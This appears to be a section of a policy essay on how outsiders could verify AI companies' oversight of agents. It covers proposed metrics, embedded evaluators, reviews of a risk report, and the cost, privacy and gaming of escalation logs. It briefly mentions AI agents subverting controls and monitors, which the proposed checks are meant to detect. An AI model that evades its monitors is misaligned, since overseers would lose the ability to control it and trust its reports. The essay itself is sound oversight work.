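### Proposals for outside verification

For now, outsiders depend mostly on what companies agree to measure and share. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. The researchers recommend starting with the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how staff divide their time, and what permissions AI systems have. They expect that recording cases of AI systems subverting controls will take more effort, and that retrospective studies of how well oversight worked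 will take the most.

Figures for staff time are useful only alongside the volume of work. If agents raise twice as many requests and staff spend 20% more time reviewing them, each request gets 40% less review time on average, but an auditor who saw only the total hours might conclude that oversight had improved.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes three levels of assurance for claims about individual agents. First, a company compiles its own evidence. Next, it tests the agent in the environment where it works. Finally, an independent assessor runs the same tests. For escalations, the company would publish the one-page report, check it with planted requests, and then let an outsider repeat the work from the original log.

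Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company, could do that last step. In September 2026 leading developers committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because risk also depends on things like how a company responds to worrying behaviour. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators of monitoring also examine whether the monitors can be trusted, and whether a company would properly disclose an agent's attempt to subvert the monitors.

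Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also shared extensive non-public data. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

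An auditor of escalations needs the underlying log, because a company's report alone doesn't let a reviewer look for deleted rows or compare old extracts with new ones. The auditor also needs the right to disclose redactions. Companies may not offer this much. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access alone won't achieve much if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

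### Cost, privacy and gaming

Storing the records costs little, so expense is a weak reason not to keep them. Even if each request produced 20 entries of 200 characters, 1,000 requests would need about 4 megabytes. Connecting the systems that hold the different timestamps would take more work, and reviewers' time would be a bigger expense still. Thirty planted tests a week at five minutes each would take reviewers two and a half hours, and real requests could wait longer as a result. A small company with low-risk agents could reasonably keep the full record but run the tests only a few times a year.

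Privacy is a stronger objection, because a log of when each reviewer opened and decided each request is a detailed record of how individuals work. Managers could use it to push people to answer faster, which would make careful review less likely. The auditor needs to know which requests had the same reviewer but not who that person was, so codes can replace names, although in a team of three it may still be easy to work out who is who. The text of the requests may also contain customers' data or trade secrets, so most of the analysis should use only times and categories, and the auditor should see the text of only a small sample.

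Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with auditors or government officials, and having governments collect some of them confidentially and combine them across the industry. Industry totals would show trends but not whether one company was ignoring its queue, so access for auditors matters more where companies keep their individual figures private.

Companies and reviewers can also game any published figure, for example by escalating less or approving everything immediately. Planted tests can catch both tactics if they begin with an agent's action rather than a request already in the queue, because either tactic would let a dangerous action through. The company could still tune its monitors to tests it knew in advance, so the auditor should write new ones each time and keep them secret until the results are in.
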